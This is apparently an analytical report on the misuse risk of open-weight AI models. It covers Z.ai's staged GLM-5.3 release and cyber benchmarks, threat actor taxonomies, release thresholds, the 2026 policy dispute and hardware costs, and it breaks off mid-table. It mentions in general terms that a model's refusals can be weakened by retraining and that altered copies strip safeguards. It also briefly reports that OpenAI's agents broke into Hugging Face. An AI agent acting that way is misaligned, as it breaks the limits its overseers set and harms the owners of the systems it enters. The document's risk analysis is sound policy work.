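Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu AI, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 on safety grounds. When it announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said the model had become so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, said in The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay before.

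Z.ai first had vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened the API, and published the weights last. This order comes from Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework for Concordia AI and Z.ai, so it is partly the company's own account. Organisations in AI, cybersecurity, research and technology could apply to become partners, according to an outsider's copy of the application form, *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*. Z.ai also said it would limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users under a "trusted access" programme.

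Sources disagree about the day the weights became public. noze's *GLM-5.3*, a review from an Italian technology company, and Featherless' *GLM 5.3* (2026), a page from a hosting company, both give 25 August. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026), written on 29 August, gives 28 August, which is more likely to be right. It is exactly two weeks after the announcement, as Z.ai had promised, and Cornelißen gives the same date for the first compressed copies from Unsloth, an outside developer. The earlier date is probably when Z.ai created the Hugging Face page, before making it public.

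#### What Z.ai published about cyber ability

Z.ai is unusually direct about cyber ability in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, writing that it "developed faster than we expected" during post-training, the stage after the main training run that shapes a model's skills and behaviour. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws in software, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This small lead means little because all eight models on the card scored between 77% and 85%.

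Tests of turning a flaw into a working attack separate the models much better. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4 for its predecessor GLM-5.2, 78.0 for Fable 5 and 76.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the longer time limit, GLM-5.3 completed 130 of ExploitGym's 869 tasks, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2 and 293 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3's published weights were therefore much more useful to an attacker than the previous version, but still well behind the best closed models at building working attacks, the step that causes damage.

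The ExploitGym comparison needs some care. noze points out that Z.ai adjusted the time limits for each model's speed, so "six hours" is not six hours of actual time. Z.ai itself tested only GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, and took the closed models' results from elsewhere. Its footnotes explain the settings in detail, which gives other researchers a fair chance to repeat the tests.

According to the card, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of the gains came from post-training. Z.ai calls the cyber ability "emergent", but Axios reports that the company deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai must therefore have expected some improvement, though its speed may have been a surprise. More importantly, GLM-5.2's weights were already public when Z.ai more than doubled the model's ExploitBench score through further training, so the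 release-day score badly understated what a skilled team could make of it.

#### What the two weeks achieved

Z.ai published very little evidence about its hardening work. The Standard lists the protections Z.ai said it had added: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training affects the weights that people download. In its announcement, Z.ai admitted that it could not control how people modified or used the public weights.

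The model card describes neither the safeguards nor the two weeks of partner testing, and it does not make clear which version of the model Z.ai tested. The CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym results that Z.ai announced on 14 August are identical to those on the card released with the weights. Readers cannot tell whether the hardening had no effect on these scores or Z.ai did not rerun the tests.

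There is little outside evidence. In *More refusals than 5.2*, a post on the model's Hugging Face page, one user complained that GLM-5.3 refused more often than its predecessor, but attributed this to training data copied from Anthropic's Claude rather than to Z.ai's safety work. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic later tested the model and found that its refusals could be weakened while it kept most of its ordinary abilities. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours limits on open weights, so it had a reason to look for this result, but the result is to be expected from earlier research on safety training.

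Cornelißen concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the delay accomplished, which seems right. The framework Z.ai helped write sets a clearer test. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, and recommends publishing the weights in full only in the green zone, where the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and maliciously retrained versions. It recommends a restricted or staged release for yellow-zone models and halting the release of red-zone models.

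GLM-5.3 went from restricted access to full publication in two weeks. Under the framework, Z.ai should have been able to show that retrained versions of the model were also acceptable. Tse and colleagues describe the release as an example of good staging, but neither their account nor the model card includes such a result. Z.ai may have run these tests privately. The framework appeared in November, so it would be unfair to say that Z.ai broke an already published rule.

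#### The security review for large hosts

GLM-5.3 has its own licence, which noze and Cornelißen both describe as close to MIT with one added clause. The clause requires a company to pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use if its business gives others access to language models and it and its affiliates together have revenue above $10 billion over any twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it. As in Moonshot's licence, the clause does not apply to products that build the model into a specific feature, or to companies that only pass requests on to another host.

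The clause is the only licence term among these releases with a stated security purpose, but only the largest technology firms exceed its $10 billion threshold, and they usually have security teams of their own. A small hosting company such as Featherless can sell access to GLM-5.3 without any review. The clause also does not cover GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version that Z.ai released under the plain MIT licence at about the same time. By 2 September, Flash had more than four times as many downloads as the larger model. Kumari reports that Anthropic's testers got even this smaller model to build a working attack from publicly known flaws.

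### Apertus 1.5

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, the public institutions that lead Apertus, treat openness as part of their purpose. They publish the training data, code and recipes as well as the weights. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both under Apache 2.0. People download them from Hugging Face through a gate that records their agreement to an acceptable use policy and lets the project send updates to those who deploy the models.

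The gate records users' agreement to the policy, whereas Alibaba has no such agreement for Qwen. However, it only covers people who download the model through the gate, and Apache 2.0 may still override the policy. The gate is therefore most useful against an organisation that downloads the model openly, breaks the policy and has a reputation to lose.

The ability to send updates may matter more, because the project can use it to tell people who downloaded the model from its page when it has a flaw. Users can ignore a message, and those who got the files elsewhere won't receive it. But most harm from a flawed model is accidental, and a hospital or software company that hears about a problem has good reason to update.

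The gate also covers versions from each stage of post-training, which the project publishes so that researchers can follow how the models changed. These versions make misuse risk harder to estimate. A safety test on the final model doesn't cover the versions released alongside it from before the project finished its safety training, so outsiders would need to assess the whole set.

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues describe manual tests done before release in nine areas, including weapons, insurgency, offensive cybersecurity, child sexual abuse, disinformation and harmful health advice. They also note that the project's first models, released in September 2025, came with documentation following the EU AI Act's template. Apache-licensed models normally qualify for the Act's open-source exemption, so any documentation beyond the summary of training content was voluntary.

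Of the five releases, Apertus has the most careful download procedure but probably needs it least. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail models released with only their weights. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are far more capable than Apertus, and anyone can download them without accepting terms.

### What happens when a host republishes a model

Many people find a model through a host's website and never read the developer's documents. *Kimi-K2.5* (2026), NVIDIA's page for an earlier Moonshot model, shows how information about a model can change between developer and host. NVIDIA put the model on its service on 26 January 2026, the same day it appeared on Hugging Face.

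NVIDIA adds its own legal terms to Moonshot's. Its trial terms govern the service and its Open Model License governs use of the model. Moonshot's modified MIT licence appears under "Additional Information", where a quick reader might miss it. NVIDIA states that it neither owns nor developed the model, but adds that the model was built "to a third-party's requirements for this application and use case". That makes little sense for a general-purpose model and looks like standard wording that NVIDIA reuses across pages.

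NVIDIA's model page gives useful practical details, including the intended use, the supported hardware and the fact that customers may deploy the model anywhere. It also reports a CyberGym score of 41.3, compared with 50.6 for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. NVIDIA lists the composition of the test data as "Undisclosed". The known limitations cover hardware, compression and video input, but not whether the model helps with weapons or attacks.

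NVIDIA also passes responsibility for safety to the customer, who must supply guardrails before deploying the model. This is reasonable for a company that builds a product, but NVIDIA is also hosting the model, so it could monitor traffic and close accounts on its own service. The page describes no filtering or monitoring by NVIDIA. Its terms of service may give it these powers, but an outsider would still need to know whether it uses them, and would need the same information from every other host of the model.

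### Which disclosures help to estimate misuse risk

The most useful disclosures are about what a skilled user could turn the weights into. OpenAI's retraining tests and a similar study by Thinking Machines Lab examine this directly. Z.ai less deliberately provided similar evidence when it said that all of GLM-5.3's gains came from post-training, which shows how far a good team could improve a public model. Unfortunately, the model card presents this as a selling point and not as a warning.

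Capability scores help readers judge misuse risk when they cover the step that limits an attacker and compare several models. Z.ai's exploitation results meet both conditions, but its CyberGym lead mostly shows that the test no longer distinguishes strong models. Outside testers add credibility if they can test without restrictions and publish their findings. Naming them, as Thinking Machines Lab did, at least lets readers know whom to ask.

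Release dates show whether anyone had time to test a model before the weights came out, and whether the developer had already promised the date. Hosting a model before releasing its weights also produces evidence, such as what people tried to do with it and how many accounts the host closed. Z.ai's model card includes none of this from its two weeks of restricted access. A few figures on attempted misuse would have been more useful to outsiders than another benchmark, without helping an attacker.

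Licence terms are much less helpful. They can indicate which companies will host a model, and so how many users a responsible host might be able to monitor, but they give almost no information about how people use it on private machines. Hardware requirements are a better guide to who can run the model, though they change as people publish compressed copies.

### Whom the restrictions kept out, and for how long

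During Moonshot's eleven days of hosted access, anyone who could pay could use Kimi K3, but nobody outside Moonshot's circle of partners could use it where no host could see. Z.ai's controls were stricter. At first only selected partners could use GLM-5.3, which kept out ordinary criminals and hobbyists along with most legitimate users. Z.ai then opened hosted access to the public, and on 28 August the remaining controls on private use ended too. OpenAI and Apertus had no comparable period, and a gate that records users' agreement does not keep out people willing to lie.

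A developer could control downloads of the weights more strictly with Hugging Face's access system, which lets a person review each request before granting it. The outsider who copied Z.ai's partner form used this feature. Vetting downloaders this way would keep out many casual misusers, but only until one approved person published a copy, which is how Meta lost control of the first LLaMA.

Z.ai's two-week delay may have helped mainly by giving defenders time. Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or highly severe, and offered to scan open-source projects for free. Partners who had the model two weeks before everyone else could find some of the flaws that attackers would later look for. But two weeks is a short time for maintainers to write fixes and for users to install them. The benefit would be easier to judge if Z.ai reported how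 many flaws its partners had found and fixed during the delay.

OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable cyber models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. They can maintain this restriction for as long as they keep the weights private, and can remove an organisation that abuses its access. Z.ai accepted a much shorter restriction so that small security teams and open-source maintainers could run the model on their own machines, which was the purpose of the release.

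Many people still lack the hardware to run the larger models. Kimi K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download, and even the most heavily compressed version of GLM-5.3 takes up 217 gigabytes. Cornelißen argues that anyone who can afford such a machine could already have paid $20 for access to a commercial model, so the release lowers the barrier to attackers less than the headlines suggest. That is a fair point about price, but Cornelißen also notes that no provider can lock out someone who runs the model at home, which matters to a persistent attacker.

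A well-funded team could probably have reproduced GLM-5.3's abilities eventually, even without its weights. It already had the weights of GLM-5.2, and Z.ai had shown that further training on the same base was enough. The team would still have needed its own data, computing power and expertise, and two weeks may not have been long enough to do the work. After 28 August it could download GLM-5.3 instead.

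## Threat models: which actors open weights add

The value of GLM-5.3's weights depended on who downloaded them. A company with its own AI researchers saved time on work it could have done anyway, while a student with one rented server got a model that no student could have trained. A threat model describes who might misuse a model, what they can do, and how they would get from the model to actual harm. Without one, a test score is hard to interpret, because help that an expert doesn't need may be what a beginner lacks.

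### Four types of actor

The framework by Tse and colleagues sorts possible misusers by what they can do with a set of weights. As a publisher of open weights, its co-author Z.ai has a commercial interest in showing that developers can manage the risk. The framework has four types:

- Ordinary users run a model as they find it. They do not change the weights, and they rely on ready-made software and on ways round the safeguards that others have published.
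- Skilled developers have a single server and can retrain or edit a model with publicly available tools.
- Professional teams have the engineers to retrain a model fully, build agents around it and tune the whole system.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of a model developer.

This scale measures skill with AI and leaves out knowledge of weapons or hacking. A microbiologist who has never run a model counts as an ordinary user, and a professional AI team may know nothing about pathogens.

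### Six attributes

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang, then a master's student at Tsinghua University, proposed a more detailed way to describe threat actors. Before designing any test, an evaluator rates a hypothetical actor on six attributes, each with four or five tiers.

| Attribute | What it measures | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
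| Technical sophistication | Ability to run, extend or modify an AI model | Types prompts into existing interfaces | Makes advances beyond what the field thought possible |
| Prior domain knowledge | Expertise in the harmful field, without AI | None | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | Number of people and how they are organised | One person or a cluster of up to four | Institution of 100 or more |
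| Operational infrastructure | Equipment and facilities already in hand | Whatever the public can get | Large, permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | Money available to spend | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Time spent, including preparation | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

Zhang based some of the tiers on records of past attacks. In one study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. Groups with budgets this small are unlikely to pay for much AI development, so what they can do with open weights depends largely on what other people have already made from those weights.

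Two invented profiles show why the attributes matter. One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone for several months with little money. The other is a criminal group of five with more money and technical skill, little knowledge of its targets, and about a week. The researcher already knows the biology, so an evaluator should test whether the model helps with planning. For the criminals, it is better to test whether the model supplies the knowledge of targets they lack. A loose label such as "moderately capable" would fit both profiles and so wouldn't show the evaluator which test to use.

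Zhang puts the researcher in the second tier of technical sophistication, for people who run their own copy of a model, but describes someone with little experience beyond consumer chatbots, which is the first tier. This inconsistency matters for open weights because someone in the first tier needs a host or a helper, while someone in the second can work without a host watching.

### How developers describe misusers

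Many AI developers have published safety policies that commit them to extra precautions if a model develops certain dangerous abilities. Zhang read the policies of the twelve developers that had published one by 21 April 2026 and copied out every description of a threat actor. Nine of the twelve described someone who might misuse a model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and seven described a cyberattacker. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described neither.

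Developers' descriptions of these actors vary in detail. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, described a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Amazon described someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations. Google DeepMind referred to "low to medium resourced actors", and xAI referred only to "terrorists".

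Vague wording in a threat model leaves evaluators to settle practical questions, such as how many attempts to allow. A model that fails a task 95 times out of 100 looks harmless if the imagined attacker tries once, but a patient attacker with money for a hundred attempts will probably succeed. Two companies can therefore report different results on the same kind of model because they assumed different attackers, and readers of their release documents may not be able to tell that this is the reason.

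Zhang also noted that most of the developers with detailed descriptions keep their best models closed, while major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely published nothing about the actors they worry about. These developers cannot ban anyone from using their weights after release. Some companies that publish weights did give detailed descriptions, since Meta, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia are among the twelve. The survey covered only companies with a published policy, and a company may have done the analysis without publishing it.

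That has begun to change. Z.ai endorsed the four types in November 2026, and DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports DeepSeek's warning that AI greatly lowers the barrier to entry for malicious actors in both cyber and biological attacks. This warning concerns how many people could attempt an attack, and does not establish how skilled or well funded an attacker DeepSeek's testers should imitate.

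### Who is added and who was already there

Almost anyone with a browser can already use a hosted model, so publishing weights adds few new misusers. It mainly changes what each type of actor can do and whether anyone can stop them.

| Actor | Under hosted access | What published weights add |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Can use the model, but the host can refuse, monitor and ban them | Use with no host watching, and altered copies made by others |
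| Skilled developers | Prompting, and paid fine-tuning if the host offers it | Private retraining, mostly of smaller models |
| Professional teams | Agents built on the paid interface | Full retraining, with as many attempts as they can afford |
| Well-resourced actors | The same, plus the means to build a comparable model | Savings in time and money |

Open weights make the most difference for the actors in the middle two rows, who know how to retrain a model but could not have built a comparable one themselves. With only hosted access, they have no weights to retrain, so that skill is almost useless. Once the weights are public, they can use it.

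The most capable actors gain less from open weights. In a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that his main fear is an authoritarian government with better AI than the United States, and that open release is irrelevant to this. He added that the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and hands to the Chinese military. His argument is persuasive for a state with a strong AI industry. A smaller state or a large criminal organisation that has money but no experience training models would gain more from downloading open weights.

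Ordinary users gain least from the original weights, because most of them would find a hosted chatbot easier to use, and often better. The exceptions are people whom a host has banned and people who would not type their plans into a system that keeps records. Hosts do catch such people, as when Anthropic banned Claude accounts, but no developer would have seen the same work if it had been done on a privately run model.

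### One altered copy serves the weaker actors

Tse and colleagues argue that the links between the four types of actor matter more than any type alone. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards, or train it to be better at something dangerous, and then publish the result. Less skilled users then only have to download it, so the difficult work needs to be done only once, by one team anywhere in the world.

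Something similar happens with hosted models when people share prompts that get past the safeguards, but a host that learns of such a prompt can block it for every user at once. An altered copy of an open-weight model keeps working, and people can still share it after the site that first carried it takes it down. The people who make these copies may not mean any harm. Some remove refusals for research or because they find them annoying, and Hugging Face already lists thousands of such copies.

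An altered copy of a model gives its users the AI skill of the people who altered it, and perhaps some knowledge of the harmful field, but not a laboratory, an organisation or patience. It therefore supplies more of what an attack requires in cybersecurity, where much of the work happens on a computer, than in biology, where someone still has to obtain and handle materials.

Hardware also limits who can use an altered copy. Tse and colleagues write elsewhere in their framework that misuse of the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and retraining these models takes so much computing power. This seems to conflict with their point about ordinary users, but both can be true if most people use altered copies of smaller models, or if a host serves a large altered copy to anyone who pays. Their point about ordinary users is therefore strongest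 for models that fit on ordinary machines.

### An illustration with many teams

Publishing weights also increases the number of people looking for ways to improve a model's performance. The figures below are invented to illustrate this, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose each team that works on the published weights has an independent 1% chance of finding a stronger elicitation method than the developer's. The probability that at least one of n teams succeeds is then 1 - 0.99^n. This is about 10% for 10 teams, roughly the number a developer might invite to test a model before release, and about 95% for 300 teams.

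Independence means that one team's chance of success is the same whether or not another team fails. Real teams read the same papers and use the same tools, so they tend to miss the same things. If the 300 teams behaved like 30 groups whose members always succeed or fail together, the probability that at least one team succeeds would drop to about 26% (1 - 0.99^30).

The teams also all work on the same model, and it may have no stronger elicitation to find, for example because the developer kept dangerous material out of the training data. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a stronger elicitation exists, and that each team has a 2% chance of finding it if it does. A single team's overall chance is still 1%, but the probability that at least one of the 300 teams succeeds is now about 50%, and adding more teams cannot raise it above 50%.

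Weaker actors benefit only if a successful team publishes its altered copy. If 300 teams each had a 1% chance of success and one successful team in ten published, the chance of a public altered copy would be 1 - 0.999^300, or about 26%. Later teams may have a better than 1% chance because they can learn from earlier teams' published work, and the weights stay available for years while new teams arrive and methods improve.

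A developer's own test is one attempt by one team, usually over a few weeks. Even if that team were twenty times as likely to succeed as an outside team, it would miss the stronger elicitation four times out of five. That miss rate matters more here than the 95% figure. Developers who publish weights need to leave a margin between the capability they measured and the level they would consider dangerous.

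### The case for lower release thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will withhold a model or add protection. Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold should be lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

Risk can be assessed by where people deploy the model, who might misuse it, what dangerous abilities it provides, and how well society can withstand the harm. Hosting a fairly capable model can be acceptable because the host's filters, monitoring and bans reduce some of the risk. Publishing the weights removes those controls and gives every type of actor access, with no way to exclude any of them. The same abilities therefore create more risk, so a model that is acceptable to host may be too dangerous to release openly.

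The logic seems right, but a developer cannot work out from it how much lower to set its thresholds. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each dimension, and they accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. They also allow for thresholds to rise over time if outsiders find flaws and build defences.

A lower threshold could count the same danger twice. One reason to lower it is that people can retrain a model to do more than its release-day score suggests. But a developer that has already retrained the model and measured its worst-case capability has accounted for much of this risk. The remaining risks are that use is not monitored, the model cannot be recalled, and outsiders may get more out of it through retraining than the developer's team did. So the threshold should drop furthest for developers who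 have tested only the model they are releasing.

The difference between hosted and open-weight releases matters more when test results are uncertain. In February 2026, as Zhang recounts, Anthropic admitted that even after extensive testing it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Because Anthropic hosts the model, it could release it and keep monitoring its use. A developer with the same result for an open-weight model would have to settle the question before publishing the weights.

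According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek assesses downloadable weights separately from its website and API, and tests the weights without the service's safeguards. It places each model in one of three tiers for each of four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
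|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, safeguards and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval, and documented evidence of a sufficient margin below DeepSeek's red lines |

The committee has at least seven members from management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and it can call in outside experts. Liu doubts whether companies will follow rules they write for themselves when those rules conflict with commercial interests. The policy was two days old on 5 December, so no release had tested it yet.

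### Marginal risk

People who favour open release usually respond that what matters is marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to what a misuser could already do. If a model of similar ability is already free to download, they argue, holding back another one protects nobody and deprives researchers and businesses of its use. Tse and colleagues accept this argument for models that only offer abilities that are cheap and available elsewhere, and OpenAI made a similar comparison before it released gpt-oss.

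How much a model adds to misuse risk then depends on the baseline. In a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, which Zhang summarises, beginners using leading closed models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as beginners who had only internet search. The models added a great deal over search, but any one of them might have added nothing for someone who already had access to another. Doing well on these written tasks doesn't show that someone could build a weapon, but the baseline would matter just as much in a more realistic test.

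The right baseline also depends on the actor. A lone amateur may have only search engines and hosted chatbots. A professional team's baseline is the best open model it can already retrain, which is much harder to improve on. Zhang likens studies that don't specify the actor to measurements of change from different zero points. A finding of "little marginal risk" is therefore incomplete unless the developer specifies the actor.

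Using closed models as the baseline without adjustment is also a mistake. An open-weight model that only matches a hosted one may have no new abilities, but it makes the same abilities available to people whom the host would have refused or banned. DeepSeek's first tier avoids this by comparing a candidate with the strongest open-weight model.

That comparison still has the weakness noted with Inkling, which is that each release raises the baseline for the next. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. The least careful developer can then set the standard for the others. Marginal risk is a sound way to judge a model that resembles its predecessors, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous open models as a group should be allowed to become.

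### Misuse of hosted models

A fair comparison has to include misuse of hosted models. Tse and colleagues note that customers have overridden safety training through hosted fine-tuning, and that people have also misused closed chat services. The banned Claude accounts are evidence for both sides, because people misused a closed model and its host stopped them.

The programmer who blogs as antirez calls open weights the mildest of AI's risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a closed laboratory, during tests of a new model or through a mistake by one of the few people with access, and points to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July. He may well be right about accidents. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they found no substantial evidence that open release increases it. But a higher risk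 of accidents at laboratories does not reduce the risk that a stranger will use a downloaded model in an attack.

### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Supporters also argue that open weights help people protect software and infrastructure, as they helped Hugging Face's staff during the July break-in. A security team can adapt an open model to its own systems, run it where confidential data has to stay, and keep using it if a provider changes its rules.

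Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* quotes Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, saying that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation replied that everyone can see the flaws in an open model, and so people can fix them. Fixing flaws this way works well for ordinary software, because users install the repaired version and the old one gradually falls out of use. Defenders also benefit from a repaired model, but attackers can keep using the flawed version, and some will prefer it.

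Tse and colleagues argue that open weights lower overall risk only if defensive uses spread faster than models improve and reach attackers. Zhang is more pessimistic about cybersecurity, because an attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to cover every weakness and cannot yet fully trust AI tools in the most sensitive systems. He cites early polling in which experts leaned towards an advantage for attackers, at least in the short term.

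How much open weights help defenders probably differs by field. Software maintainers can find a flaw with the same model an attacker uses and release a fix within days. Amodei expects a much worse imbalance in biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine campaign takes years even in the best case. Defenders there need factories and trials more than model weights. The argument that open weights help defenders is therefore much stronger for a model that is good at finding software flaws than for one that is good at virology.

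### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

These arguments became a public dispute in the summer of 2026, after Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a much lower price. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of copying American models through distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter urging Washington not to over-restrict open models. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, counted 25 companies backing it that day. Google, Meta and OpenAI signed, and Anthropic became the best-known company not to.

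The letter, on Microsoft's website, argues that prohibition is the wrong response to the "real and distinct risks" of open weights. The signatories want to avoid "premature restrictions". They deny that closed systems are safer by default, because outsiders cannot always see when a closed system fails. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

Amodei replied three days later that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese models because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to carry out an attack. Such a ban would restrict the users who pose the least danger, while more dangerous users would keep their copies.

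He disagreed with the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. He proposed mandatory pre-release testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Smaller models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He also wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation.

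The two sides are closer than the coverage suggested, but they differ over whether protections should wait for demonstrated harm. The signatories favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That is a reasonable standard for a hosted service, whose owner can correct it after an incident, but with published weights it means acting after others already have copies. Amodei would test for danger in advance, but he does not specify in his post what should happen to an open-weight model that fails. If nobody may publish such a model, mandatory testing amounts to a ban on some open models, which many of the signatories fear.

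Each side also has money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Microsoft and Amazon rent out the servers, and Anthropic sells access to closed models, which cheap open models undercut. Their arguments may still be right, but these interests are a reason to look for independent evidence.

Some opponents of restriction rely less on claims about attackers. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater danger at present is government favouring one way of building AI over another, which would harm innovation and liberty. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. A threat model cannot address these arguments because it covers only the people who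 might do harm. Someone could accept all the claims here about altered copies and lower thresholds and still decide that the benefit is worth the risk.

American law also has limited reach over developers abroad, as MacCarthy conceded. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China, and thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too.

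In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Xi Jinping used a July speech both to encourage open source and to call for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the Chinese government has not decided how to balance the two. Because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, a testing rule that left out China would miss the releases that add the most to what anyone can download.

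## What it costs to run or retrain a downloaded model

A downloaded model is useless without a computer that can load it. For this reason, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mostly from well-resourced actors. Arithmetic and current prices are enough to check most of that claim.

### The memory rule

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit into fast memory, usually that of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI calculation. The memory needed depends on the number of weights, or parameters, and on how many bits the computer uses to store each one. A byte is eight bits, so:

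memory in bytes ≈ parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers have usually stored each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes. Quantisation rounds the weights to fewer bits. A 16-bit number can have 65,536 different values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the rounded model is a somewhat worse copy of the original. The loss in quality is usually small at 8 bits and grows as the number of bits falls.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes (TB) at 4 bits each. Digital Trends, a technology news site, also gives the 1.4 TB figure. The actual download is 1.56 TB, or about 4.5 bits per parameter, presumably because Moonshot stores some parts of the model more precisely. Running the model requires additional memory for the text it is processing, and this grows with the length of the text and the number of users.

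GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion parameters, according to the file data in Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3*. The rule gives a size of about 1,500 GB at 16 bits and 750 GB at 8 bits. The table shows the sizes of the full model and of Unsloth's compressed copies. The last column applies the rule in reverse.

| Version of GLM-5.3 | File size | Average bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed, 16-bit | 1,508 GB | 16.0 |
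| 8-bit | 801 GB | 8.5 |
| 4-bit, larger | 467 GB | 5.0 |
| 4-bit, smaller | 365 GB | 3.9 |
| 2-bit | 254 GB | 2.7 |
| 1-bit | 217 GB | 2.3 |

A true 1-bit version would take only 94 GB. The version labeled 1-bit takes 217 GB because people who compress a model keep its most sensitive parts in more bits, so the label describes only the most compressed parts. Cornelißen still expects a clear loss of quality in this version, and the scores Z.ai published for GLM-5.3 probably don't fully apply to it.

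### Total and active parameters

Kimi K3 has a mixture-of-experts design, which is common among very large open-weight models. Its weights fall into many groups, or "experts", and the model uses only a few groups for each token (a word or piece of a word). It uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token, or less than 4%.

The memory a model needs depends on its total parameters, because the next token may need a different group of them. Speed depends mostly on the active parameters, because the chip has to read each of them from memory to produce a token. At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3's active parameters take up 52 GB. A machine that reads 1,000 GB per second, an illustrative figure, could therefore produce at most about 19 tokens per second. If all 2.8 trillion parameters were active, each token would take 1.4 seconds.

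The older Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token. At 4 bits it needs only 203 GB, but the same machine could produce at most five tokens per second. Kimi K3 is seven times larger but, once loaded, would run about four times faster. The mixture-of-experts design therefore suits people with a lot of memory but modest processing power, such as owners of an expensive desktop computer.

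A hosting company can load a model once and serve many customers from the same copy, which spreads the cost of the memory among them. Someone who wants a private copy has to pay for all the memory alone, and the GPUs sit idle whenever that person isn't using them.

### Hardware and rental prices

The rental prices in the table come from *GPU Cloud Pricing*, the November 2026 price list of Runpod, which rents out GPUs by the second. The memory column covers only the weights, and the GPUs in the next column leave some room for working memory.

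| Model | Memory for weights | GPUs that hold it | Rent per hour | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small: 30 billion parameters at 4 bits | 15 GB | One RTX 4090 (24 GB) | $0.89 | $21 |
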